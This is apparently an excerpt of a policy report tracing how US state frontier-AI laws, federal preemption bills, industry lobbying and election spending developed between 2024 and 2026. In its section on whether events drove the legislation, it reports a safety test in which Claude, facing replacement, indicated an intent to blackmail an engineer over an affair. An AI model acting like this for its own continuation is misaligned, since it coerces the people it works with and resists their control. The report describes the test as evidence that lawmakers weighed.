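A defeated bill supplied much of the text of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed nine months later. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it, and California enacted SB 53 in September, before she had decided. She signed RAISE in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the entire original text with a new one, much of it identical to California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

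The new text even repeats the Californian finding about due care. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts. One change made the law stricter. The original RAISE counted harm to 100 people as critical, while California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York adopted, starts at just over 50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks that the two states require as identical. The wording differs slightly, since California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

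MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York kept several of its own provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. But New York also adopted California's definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline now applies to fewer events. Wiener's 2025 concession to opponents in Sacramento thus became part of New York's law about six months later. This is probably the best state-level evidence that an early bargain shaped a later one.

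New York adopted the template but also went further on enforcement, giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to write rules and to charge the largest developers for the office's costs. California's law gives no state body such broad powers.

New York's reasons for changing course are less clear. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and companies were already preparing to comply with it. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws days before Hochul signed RAISE, according to National Law Review. Using California's text weakened the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of laws. Hochul wanted a narrower law and would probably have asked for one even without SB 53. But she would have had no enacted text to copy, and the result might have been a trimmed version of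 RAISE that kept some ban on dangerous releases.

### Illinois restores the audits

The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by 29 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California law and the amended New York law. The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither of the other two states has this requirement. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, which gives developers some time to build their compliance programmes, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

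| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶, or distilled from such a model | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Money threshold | $100m of computing | $500m revenue for heavier duties | $100m of computing ($5m if distilled) | $500m revenue for heavier duties | $500m revenue for heavier duties |
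| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 10%, then 30% of training compute cost | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

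The three enacted laws also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The return of audits is evidence against a strong form of lock-in. For about nine months after SB 53, no American frontier law required audits, and then a third state's law did.

But Illinois's audits are narrower than those proposed in 2024. SB 1047's auditors would have followed state regulations and assessed whether a developer had met duties that included reasonable care. In Illinois, the auditor assesses compliance with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Since that law mostly requires a company to write a plan, follow it and report incidents, the auditor will largely be checking whether the company kept its own promises. Audits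 were easy for Illinois to add because they fit California's existing structure, while a ban on risky releases would have required a different kind of law.

The shared template also lets a company satisfy all three states by publishing one safety plan on its website, whereas carmakers had to build different cars for California. Another state that uses the same text adds little compliance work, while one that departs from it adds much more. Companies and drafters therefore have a reason to stay with the template. This pattern is close to what Pierson calls increasing returns.

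Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". If so, a fourth state has less reason to legislate, since its residents can already read the same safety plans and will soon be able to read the same audit reports. A slow year for state bills wouldn't then prove that the states had lost interest.

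### What Congress offered the states

Federal attempts to displace state AI law began before any state had a frontier law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Much of the dispute was about children, artists and discrimination. In the Senate, sponsors tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and briefly agreed on five years, with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. That deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

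The vote probably did more than any other decision since 2023 to make the later state laws possible, although frontier AI was hardly the reason for it. Wiener added the safety duties to SB 53 in the same month, and the House version would have stopped California from enforcing them until 2035. The Senate's version was weaker, because a state could have kept its laws by refusing the broadband money. Whether California would have done so is hard to guess.

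House Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. Trump signed his order on 11 December. It directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. The exception for child safety addressed one of the main objections that had defeated the moratorium. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

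Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that the New York and California frontier laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge. The order did not stop the states. Hochul signed RAISE within days of the order and signed the act's replacement in March. Illinois passed SB 315 with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes it as a "Broadly Bipartisan Bill".

By the summer of 2026, the state frontier laws had become a central subject of the federal bills. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In July, their FRONTIER Act limited preemption to transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Illinois had made auditing a state requirement 17 days earlier. The sponsors seem to have based the bill's scope on what the states had already done.

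The SAFE AI Act outline of November offered the states more than the FRONTIER Act did, because its federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed. Illinois could keep its own audit rule, which the FRONTIER Act would probably replace with whatever Congress required, and another state could still revive SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

The state laws already allowed for a federal one. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, and New York copied this provision. SB 53 also directs the department that reviews its definitions to align them with federal ones where consistent with the law's purposes. These clauses make a state law easier to replace with a similar federal one and give Congress a reason to use similar terms.

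California and Illinois also bar their own cities and counties from regulating frontier AI. Legislators in both states therefore accepted the argument against a patchwork of laws when it applied to local governments, while defending their own right to legislate alongside Congress.

### Did events matter more than earlier bills?

The federal bills of 2026 came soon after both new state laws and Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Mythos, so an alarmed Congress might have acted even if California had passed nothing. Comparing the dates of the main changes in the text with the events just before them gives some idea of which explanation fits.

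| Date | Change in the text | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | RAISE passes with a clause on distilled models | DeepSeek's low-cost model, January |
| July 2025 | Safety plans and incident reports enter SB 53 | Expert report, 17 June; Senate vote on the moratorium, 1 July |
| September 2025 | SB 53 appears without its audits | Objections from business groups |
| March 2026 | New York adopts most of California's text | SB 53, September; Trump's order, December |
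| May 2026 | Illinois passes audits | Mythos, April |
| June 2026 | House draft pairs federal duties with a three-year limit on state laws | Mythos, April; Illinois bill, 29 May |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act narrows preemption | Illinois law signed, 6 July |
| November 2026 | SAFE AI outline would keep stricter state laws | Midterm elections, 3 November |

In the first row, DeepSeek probably changed the text of a bill. RAISE covered distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones) that cost more than $5 million in computing, a little less than the reported cost of DeepSeek's final training run. The 2026 amendments deleted that clause when New York adopted California's definition, so California's earlier law had more influence on the amended text than DeepSeek did. New York's drafters apparently took DeepSeek as a reason to cover cheaper models, while business groups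 opposing SB 53 cited it to argue that a revenue threshold would miss dangerous developers.

Evidence of danger did not always make bills stricter. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 described a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, and indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer. It also described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Yet the bill had just lost its audit requirement. Laboratory results may alarm politicians less than a commercial model that can break into real systems.

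In 2026 there is a stronger case that events, rather than state laws, were the main pressure for federal legislation. The June draft, which offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption, came eight months after SB 53 became law but only about two months after Mythos. If state laws had been the main pressure, the exchange might have appeared sooner, perhaps in the winter. But state pressure was also building that spring, as New York finished its amendments in March and Illinois passed its bill in May, so the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

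Earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ threshold, transparency duties and incident reports appeared in state bills, but no enacted state law has a comparable power to suspend a model. The vetoed SB 1047 came closest by requiring companies to be able to switch off their own models, but it left the decision mostly to them. A suspension power looks much more like a response to Mythos, as do the voluntary federal reviews of new models that Trump set up in June. Mythos probably explains why Congress moved in mid-2026 and why it considered stronger powers, while the state laws explain much of the bill's basic structure.

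The Senate's voting rules could also explain the growing concessions. The 2025 moratorium was part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, so Republicans could hope to pass it alone. An ordinary bill usually needs sixty votes, which in 2026 meant Democratic support, and Democrats were unlikely to give up state laws without getting something in return. Trahan, a Democrat, was a sponsor of both the June draft and the July bill. The need for Democratic votes could by itself have led to federal duties and narrower preemption, though the two parties would have had less to bargain over without the state laws.

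The election can't have caused the changes of June and July unless the sponsors already expected its result. It is a more plausible explanation for the SAFE AI outline, which appeared sixteen days after the vote. But members of both parties rarely negotiate an outline that quickly, so the result may have affected its timing more than its content. One of the three, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican from Utah, which the White House had pressed over the state's AI legislation, and she may have had reasons to protect state laws whoever won in November.

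## Who organised, and what surveys show

The bills changed partly because the companies and groups fighting over them changed position. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Two months after the veto, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the fight had left behind an organised opposition to AI safety laws. The critics had kept fighting even after large concessions, and Leicht expected them to do better next time because they already knew one another and which arguments to use. This is a prediction of policy feedback from a failed bill, and only half of it has come true. The opposition did organise, and in August 2025 it launched an election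 fund of about $100 million. But SB 53 became law ten months after Leicht wrote, although its opponents had persuaded Wiener to drop the audits.

The opposition to SB 53 also weakens the idea, drawn from Vogel's history of business lobbying, that a law aimed at a few large developers should make few enemies. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* names two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber for Progress, among the opponents. Most of the Consumer Technology Association's members do not train frontier models.

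### OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024, OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, not the states. But by April 2026, a spokesperson was citing the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York and expressing hope that state laws would inform a national one (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

That month the two companies backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI's bill would have protected a developer from liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a bill that combined incident reports with liability for serious harm to children. Neither became the state's frontier AI law. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which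 requires yearly audits and which both companies had endorsed before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

They split again within months. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic and safety groups support it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In August OpenAI wrote to urge the legislators to copy Illinois instead, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which summarised a report in The Information.

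OpenAI's letters look like what Pierson's theory predicts, a company defending an existing rule against a stricter one, but the motive was more likely tactical. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so OpenAI can hardly have spent much on complying with them. Once a state has passed a moderate law, however, a company can oppose a stronger bill without opposing regulation. The Illinois law made audits normal, and it also gave opponents of more frequent checks a respectable alternative to recommend.

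Anthropic's position became harder to classify in October 2026, when Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws Anthropic had supported. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have registered with the department without needing a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least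 demanding checks at the lowest price.

Safety groups that had campaigned alongside Anthropic were furious. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could close the policy window and prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the text with only a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted this reply and objected that a circulated draft can still serve as a template or anchor.

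Hashim's worry is reasonable if Congress passes a weak ceiling. But the episode also shows that the alliances are unsettled, because a firmly established coalition would not have needed to bargain with its largest donor in public. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic had said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Unions, child-safety groups and state officials

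SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047 in 2024. Leicht thought such allies were risky for safety campaigners, because opponents could say that a union only wanted to slow down the technology that threatened its members' jobs.

The 2025 moratorium brought in many more groups. Forty state attorneys general of both parties signed a letter against it. Child-safety organisations such as Common Sense Media also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise that she thought would let technology companies keep exploiting children. Few of them had taken part in the fight over SB 1047, and most were defending laws on subjects other than catastrophic risk. Because the moratorium threatened every state AI law, they had a reason to work with those who cared about frontier models.

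By June 2026 labour unions and consumer advocates were attacking Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Two education unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, also gave money to a new campaign group that attacks candidates friendly to the AI industry.

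State officials have been less consistent. Newsom vetoed one frontier bill and signed the next. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Among other Democratic governors, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has tried to attract data centres, while Hochul promised during her re-election campaign to make them pay more tax, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

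### The election networks

Leading the Future, the fund launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026). The fund has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

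Public First, a rival network, started a few months later and also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, who called federal preemption a generational mistake, speaks for the network. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit wing. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

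Gage treats a third set of groups separately, because they care more about who controls AI than about catastrophic risk. Guardrails Alliance gets money from the two education unions and from employees of AI companies. Veterans of Democratic campaigns run Tomorrow Together. Both try to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who accept it. Many trackers count these groups and Public First together as "pro-safety".

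That is one reason why published totals differ. Others are that some count money raised and others money spent, and that some include the cryptocurrency industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) gives an early figure for Leading the Future's funds. The later totals come from Sledge, Gage, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. (A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates.)

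| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Over $100m | Money that Leading the Future had raised by June 2026 |
| Sledge | $50.7m | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries |
| Gage | $72.3m | Spending by AI super PACs in federal filings as of 6 November: $27.9m from Leading the Future's side, $44.4m from Public First and the groups hostile to the industry |
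| Stan | $79m | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| White | $250m | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together |

White puts crypto's share at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with Stan's figure. The industry's opponents therefore outspent it, by about $16 million on Gage's count. Being outspent is unusual for a regulated industry, but some of its opponents' money came from people inside it, including Amodei and researchers at Anthropic.

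### The campaign against Alex Bores

In June 2026 Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of RAISE, lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan says Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Fortune (2026) puts the total from all pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Sledge counts only the two main networks and gives $21.3 million for both sides together. On any of these figures, outside groups spent much more supporting Bores than opposing him.

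Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote. No AI company had spent heavily on him, and on election night he told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation.

The campaign was a clear case of an early law affecting later politics, because Leading the Future targeted Bores, who had helped to write one. It is much less clear whether the campaign deterred anyone. Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, won a House seat in November with Public First's support. Three months after Bores lost, Massachusetts legislators were still considering a stricter audit rule than Illinois's. Some deterrence is possible, because neither fact would show whether a legislator had privately decided not to sponsor a bill.

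### Safe seats and contested seats in November

Both networks had spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats.

The network lost all three races that Gage classes as competitive, which were for the South Carolina Senate seat and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. It spent the most in South Carolina, $4.8 million according to Stan. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won there, had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". The network's most notable win outside the safe seats was in Florida, where it backed a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, against a Republican whom Public First supported.

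Public First's network spent money on candidates in both parties, and a candidate's party seems to have mattered far more to the result than the network's support. Democrats it backed won House seats in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and Wiener won in San Francisco. Four of its Republican House candidates lost, and its one notable Republican winner was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by the two groups hostile to the industry lost. The figure counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so it covers ten people, nine of them Republicans. By 6 November Democrats had flipped more than 40 House seats, and many of the ten would probably have lost even without AI money against them.

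The crypto industry's results matter here because Callander used its 2024 campaign to show how quickly new money can become political power. White found that Fairshake, the industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake had claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, but two years later the industry spent $64 million opposing him and he won. Much of the industry's influence in Congress depends on members fearing it, and White thinks they now have less reason to fear it.

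Leading the Future kept more than $20 million and promises to campaign in the 2028 elections, and its opponents say they will continue too. Such organisations cost little to maintain, so they may well outlast the disputes that created them, though their donors could lose interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Data centres and a lawsuit

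On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio.

This opposition had been growing for at least a year. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which only 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, and described the issue's effect on that autumn's elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. By the following summer, Gallup found 71 per cent opposed to building AI data centres in their area, with little difference between the parties, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). The polls used different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also reports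 that opinion has turned from cautious optimism to hostility. People of both parties worry about electricity prices, water and how many jobs the centres will bring.

The ballot measures on data centres dealt with land and electricity, so the results don't show what voters think about model testing or audits. The votes still gave candidates a simple way to attack AI companies, and Andrews used it.

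Nine days after the election, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's general law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. SB 53 would have been of little use to them because it does not prohibit building models. The nonprofits sued Anthropic along with the others, although it is the main corporate donor on the safety side.

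### How state legislators divided

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (January 2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked at AI politics before the frontier laws. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also studied four laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

At that time the parties agreed on much. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Nearly three-quarters considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed about methods. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less likely to support giving government more expertise in AI.

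Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

- **How people define the problem.** An Idaho bill on software that estimates which defendants can safely go free before trial originally required proof that it was free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem. The sponsor, a Republican, changed the bill to require only that the public could inspect the software, and it passed unanimously.
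- **Which policy tool they propose.** In 2019 Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers must tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race drew a small bloc of Republican opponents, although it had no enforcement provisions.
- **Who takes part.** Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote.
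- **Where the subject belongs.** Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, so it did not become a straightforward argument about crime. Six academics testified for it, and Republicans split.

They call the last of these subsystem shopping, in which a sponsor looks for the policy area whose usual disputes will harm a bill least. Sheingate described something similar for genetically engineered crops, which went to farm committees. That arrangement lasted for decades, while sponsors of AI bills could still choose a policy area.

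Established businesses sometimes encouraged regulation. The bail insurers' trade association did much to bring about Idaho's bill, because software that helped courts release more defendants threatened its members' income. AI companies were less well prepared. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, was one of only two witnesses against the Colorado bill.

Jacobson and colleagues think agreement narrowed for three main reasons: AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions, such as racial discrimination; lobbying became better coordinated; and legislators moved from notices and consent forms to rules that cost more. They suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which each party supported light rules for its own reasons. Republicans may have hoped that a light rule would prevent a stricter one, while Democrats saw it as a first step.

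The same could be true of the frontier laws, which mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Companies that accept these laws may hope the states will go no further, while advocates may expect audits and release bans to follow. Illinois's audits are consistent with what advocates expect, and OpenAI's letters to Massachusetts are consistent with what companies hope.

The survey offers only limited support for this account. Its response rate was about 2 per cent, and legislators who answer a questionnaire on AI probably care more about the subject than those who ignore it. Nobody from California or Texas replied. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of all state legislators. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so chance alone could move a Democratic figure by some 14 points either way. All the answers predate ChatGPT, and a single survey cannot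 show that agreement narrowed afterwards. That claim rests on the case studies and on later evidence from elsewhere. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only laws that passed, so they missed any bills that party conflict had blocked.

The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi and colleagues examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said that Democrats were keener on bills protecting consumers, while both parties supported bills to attract investment. They found no sign of states copying one another's laws, so the close copying of California's text in New York and Illinois is newer, at least in AI law.

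### What voters say

In surveys, public worry about AI has not closely followed party lines. More than 70 per cent of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). In a Gallup survey that spring, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Later that year the Pew Research Center found that half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

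The parties differ more when a question is about government. Pew found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI well, which may partly reflect who was president. Jacobson and colleagues cite opinion research that finds growing party divisions over how to govern AI. So people in both parties can worry about AI and still disagree about a federal agency or a particular bill.

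AI had become a prominent issue by the November 2026 election. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. The figure does not mean that AI decided the election, because the question combined two subjects and people readily say that an issue matters when a pollster names it.

None of these polls tests whether having a law changes how much more regulation people want. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that California already requires safety plans, then ask everyone whether they want stricter rules. If the informed half were less likely to want them, that would fit the thermostatic model some political scientists use, in which demand for a policy falls as government provides more of it. If the informed half were more likely to want them, the law would have worked as a signal that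 the danger was real. Comparing Californians with other Americans would give weaker evidence, because California differed from the rest of the country before SB 53.

### Did the laws create these coalitions?

The early decisions had their clearest effects on small groups of professionals. Leading the Future began about two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and its main goal is the federal override of state AI laws that the industry failed to get in that vote. Public First exists largely to oppose Leading the Future. The fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE gave both sides experienced lobbyists, draft texts and knowledge of their allies and opponents. This fits Pierson's expectation that policy most affects interest groups that are not yet well established.

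Wealth and party may explain the states' behaviour even if earlier laws had no influence. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, studied 385 AI bills and found the most activity in two kinds of state: Democratic-leaning ones with younger populations, and high-income ones with Democratic governors. California, New York and Illinois are in both groups, and Massachusetts is in the second. Much the same states might therefore have passed frontier laws whatever happened to SB 1047. But the study counts AI bills of every kind, so it doesn't show how strict those laws would have been.

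The wider public mostly joined for other reasons. Electricity bills and local construction explain the data centre votes far better than state safety laws, which few residents could have noticed. Fortune (2025) was already reporting complaints about power prices and jobs when Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Unions also had their own reasons to oppose the industry.

The laws may still have influenced voters indirectly, through the industry's reaction to them. Axios observes that the companies' election spending made AI a more visible issue. If so, the money the industry spent in response to the state bills helped its opponents, which would be self-undermining feedback on the industry's side. The evidence is thin, because data centres would have been unpopular even without super PACs, and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere.

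The industry's opponents also want different things. Safety groups want outside checks on the most capable models, while many unions and local campaigners care more about jobs, power prices and land. The new Congress could satisfy much of the second group by making data centres pay for their own electricity, without passing a frontier AI law.

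## American agencies built, renamed or left unbuilt

Whichever coalition wins in Congress or a state capital, some office has to carry out the law. If the decisions of 2023 to 2026 created skilled offices that last, those offices could influence the next law, as the French privacy authority did when it held up the transfer of Fiat's staff records. The United States has built few such offices. Its main AI testing body survived the repeal of the executive order that led to it, but companies can still refuse to be tested.

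### What an agency needs

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argued that early AI institutions, and decisions to do without them, would probably have lock-in effects. Governments tend to respond to unexpected events with the institutions and legal texts they already have, because building new ones takes longer. Stix also thought that institutions are hard to change once they exist. The paper proposes designs for AI institutions and does not test how often either pattern occurs.

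*Policy Feedback and the Politics of Administration* (2014), by Donald Moynihan and Joe Soss, argues that a policy changes the agency that carries it out, as well as the citizens and interest groups that most earlier research on feedback had studied. The agency gains skills, routines and a sense of its purpose, and its officials then affect later politics. For example, an office that has tested AI models for two years employs people who know which tests work, and legislators will probably consult them when they write a testing law.

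Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), explains why legislators listen to some agencies and ignore others. Drug companies, doctors and members of Congress came to believe that the FDA was expert and careful, and this belief gave it more power than its statutes did. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application for thalidomide incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Carpenter shows that FDA officials had been asking for evidence of effectiveness for years, so the new law partly confirmed what the agency already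 did.

The FDA is unusually successful, and most agencies never gain such a reputation. Its history still suggests that an AI agency would need a statute that the next president cannot revoke, its own line in the budget, expert staff, outside allies and a good reputation. It also suggests that reputation matters most when an agency can keep a product off the market, since without that power Frances Kelsey could only have advised against selling thalidomide.

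### The institute that outlived its order

Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, to develop guidelines for testing AI. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST a few days later, but the order had not created it. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 therefore removed the legal basis for the reporting requirement but not for the institute.

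In 2024 the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that these agreements didn't make test results public or cover the other frontier companies. The agreements were voluntary, so the new administration had no regulation to repeal.

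In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the core mission had continued because lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public supported it (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

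The centre's list of duties supports Carvao. Slides NIST (2026) presented in March list five areas of focus for it, including the spread of AI through the American economy and competition with China. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the body's current name, it tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would have been an unusual duty for a safety institute.

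The staff's work supports MacKenzie. They still test unreleased models from companies that agree to it. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, which brought the number of developers with agreements to five. NIST also announced a task force of several agencies to assess national security risks before release, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. This continuity probably matters more for later politics than the new wording, because an administration can rewrite a list of duties much faster than it can assemble a team of evaluators.

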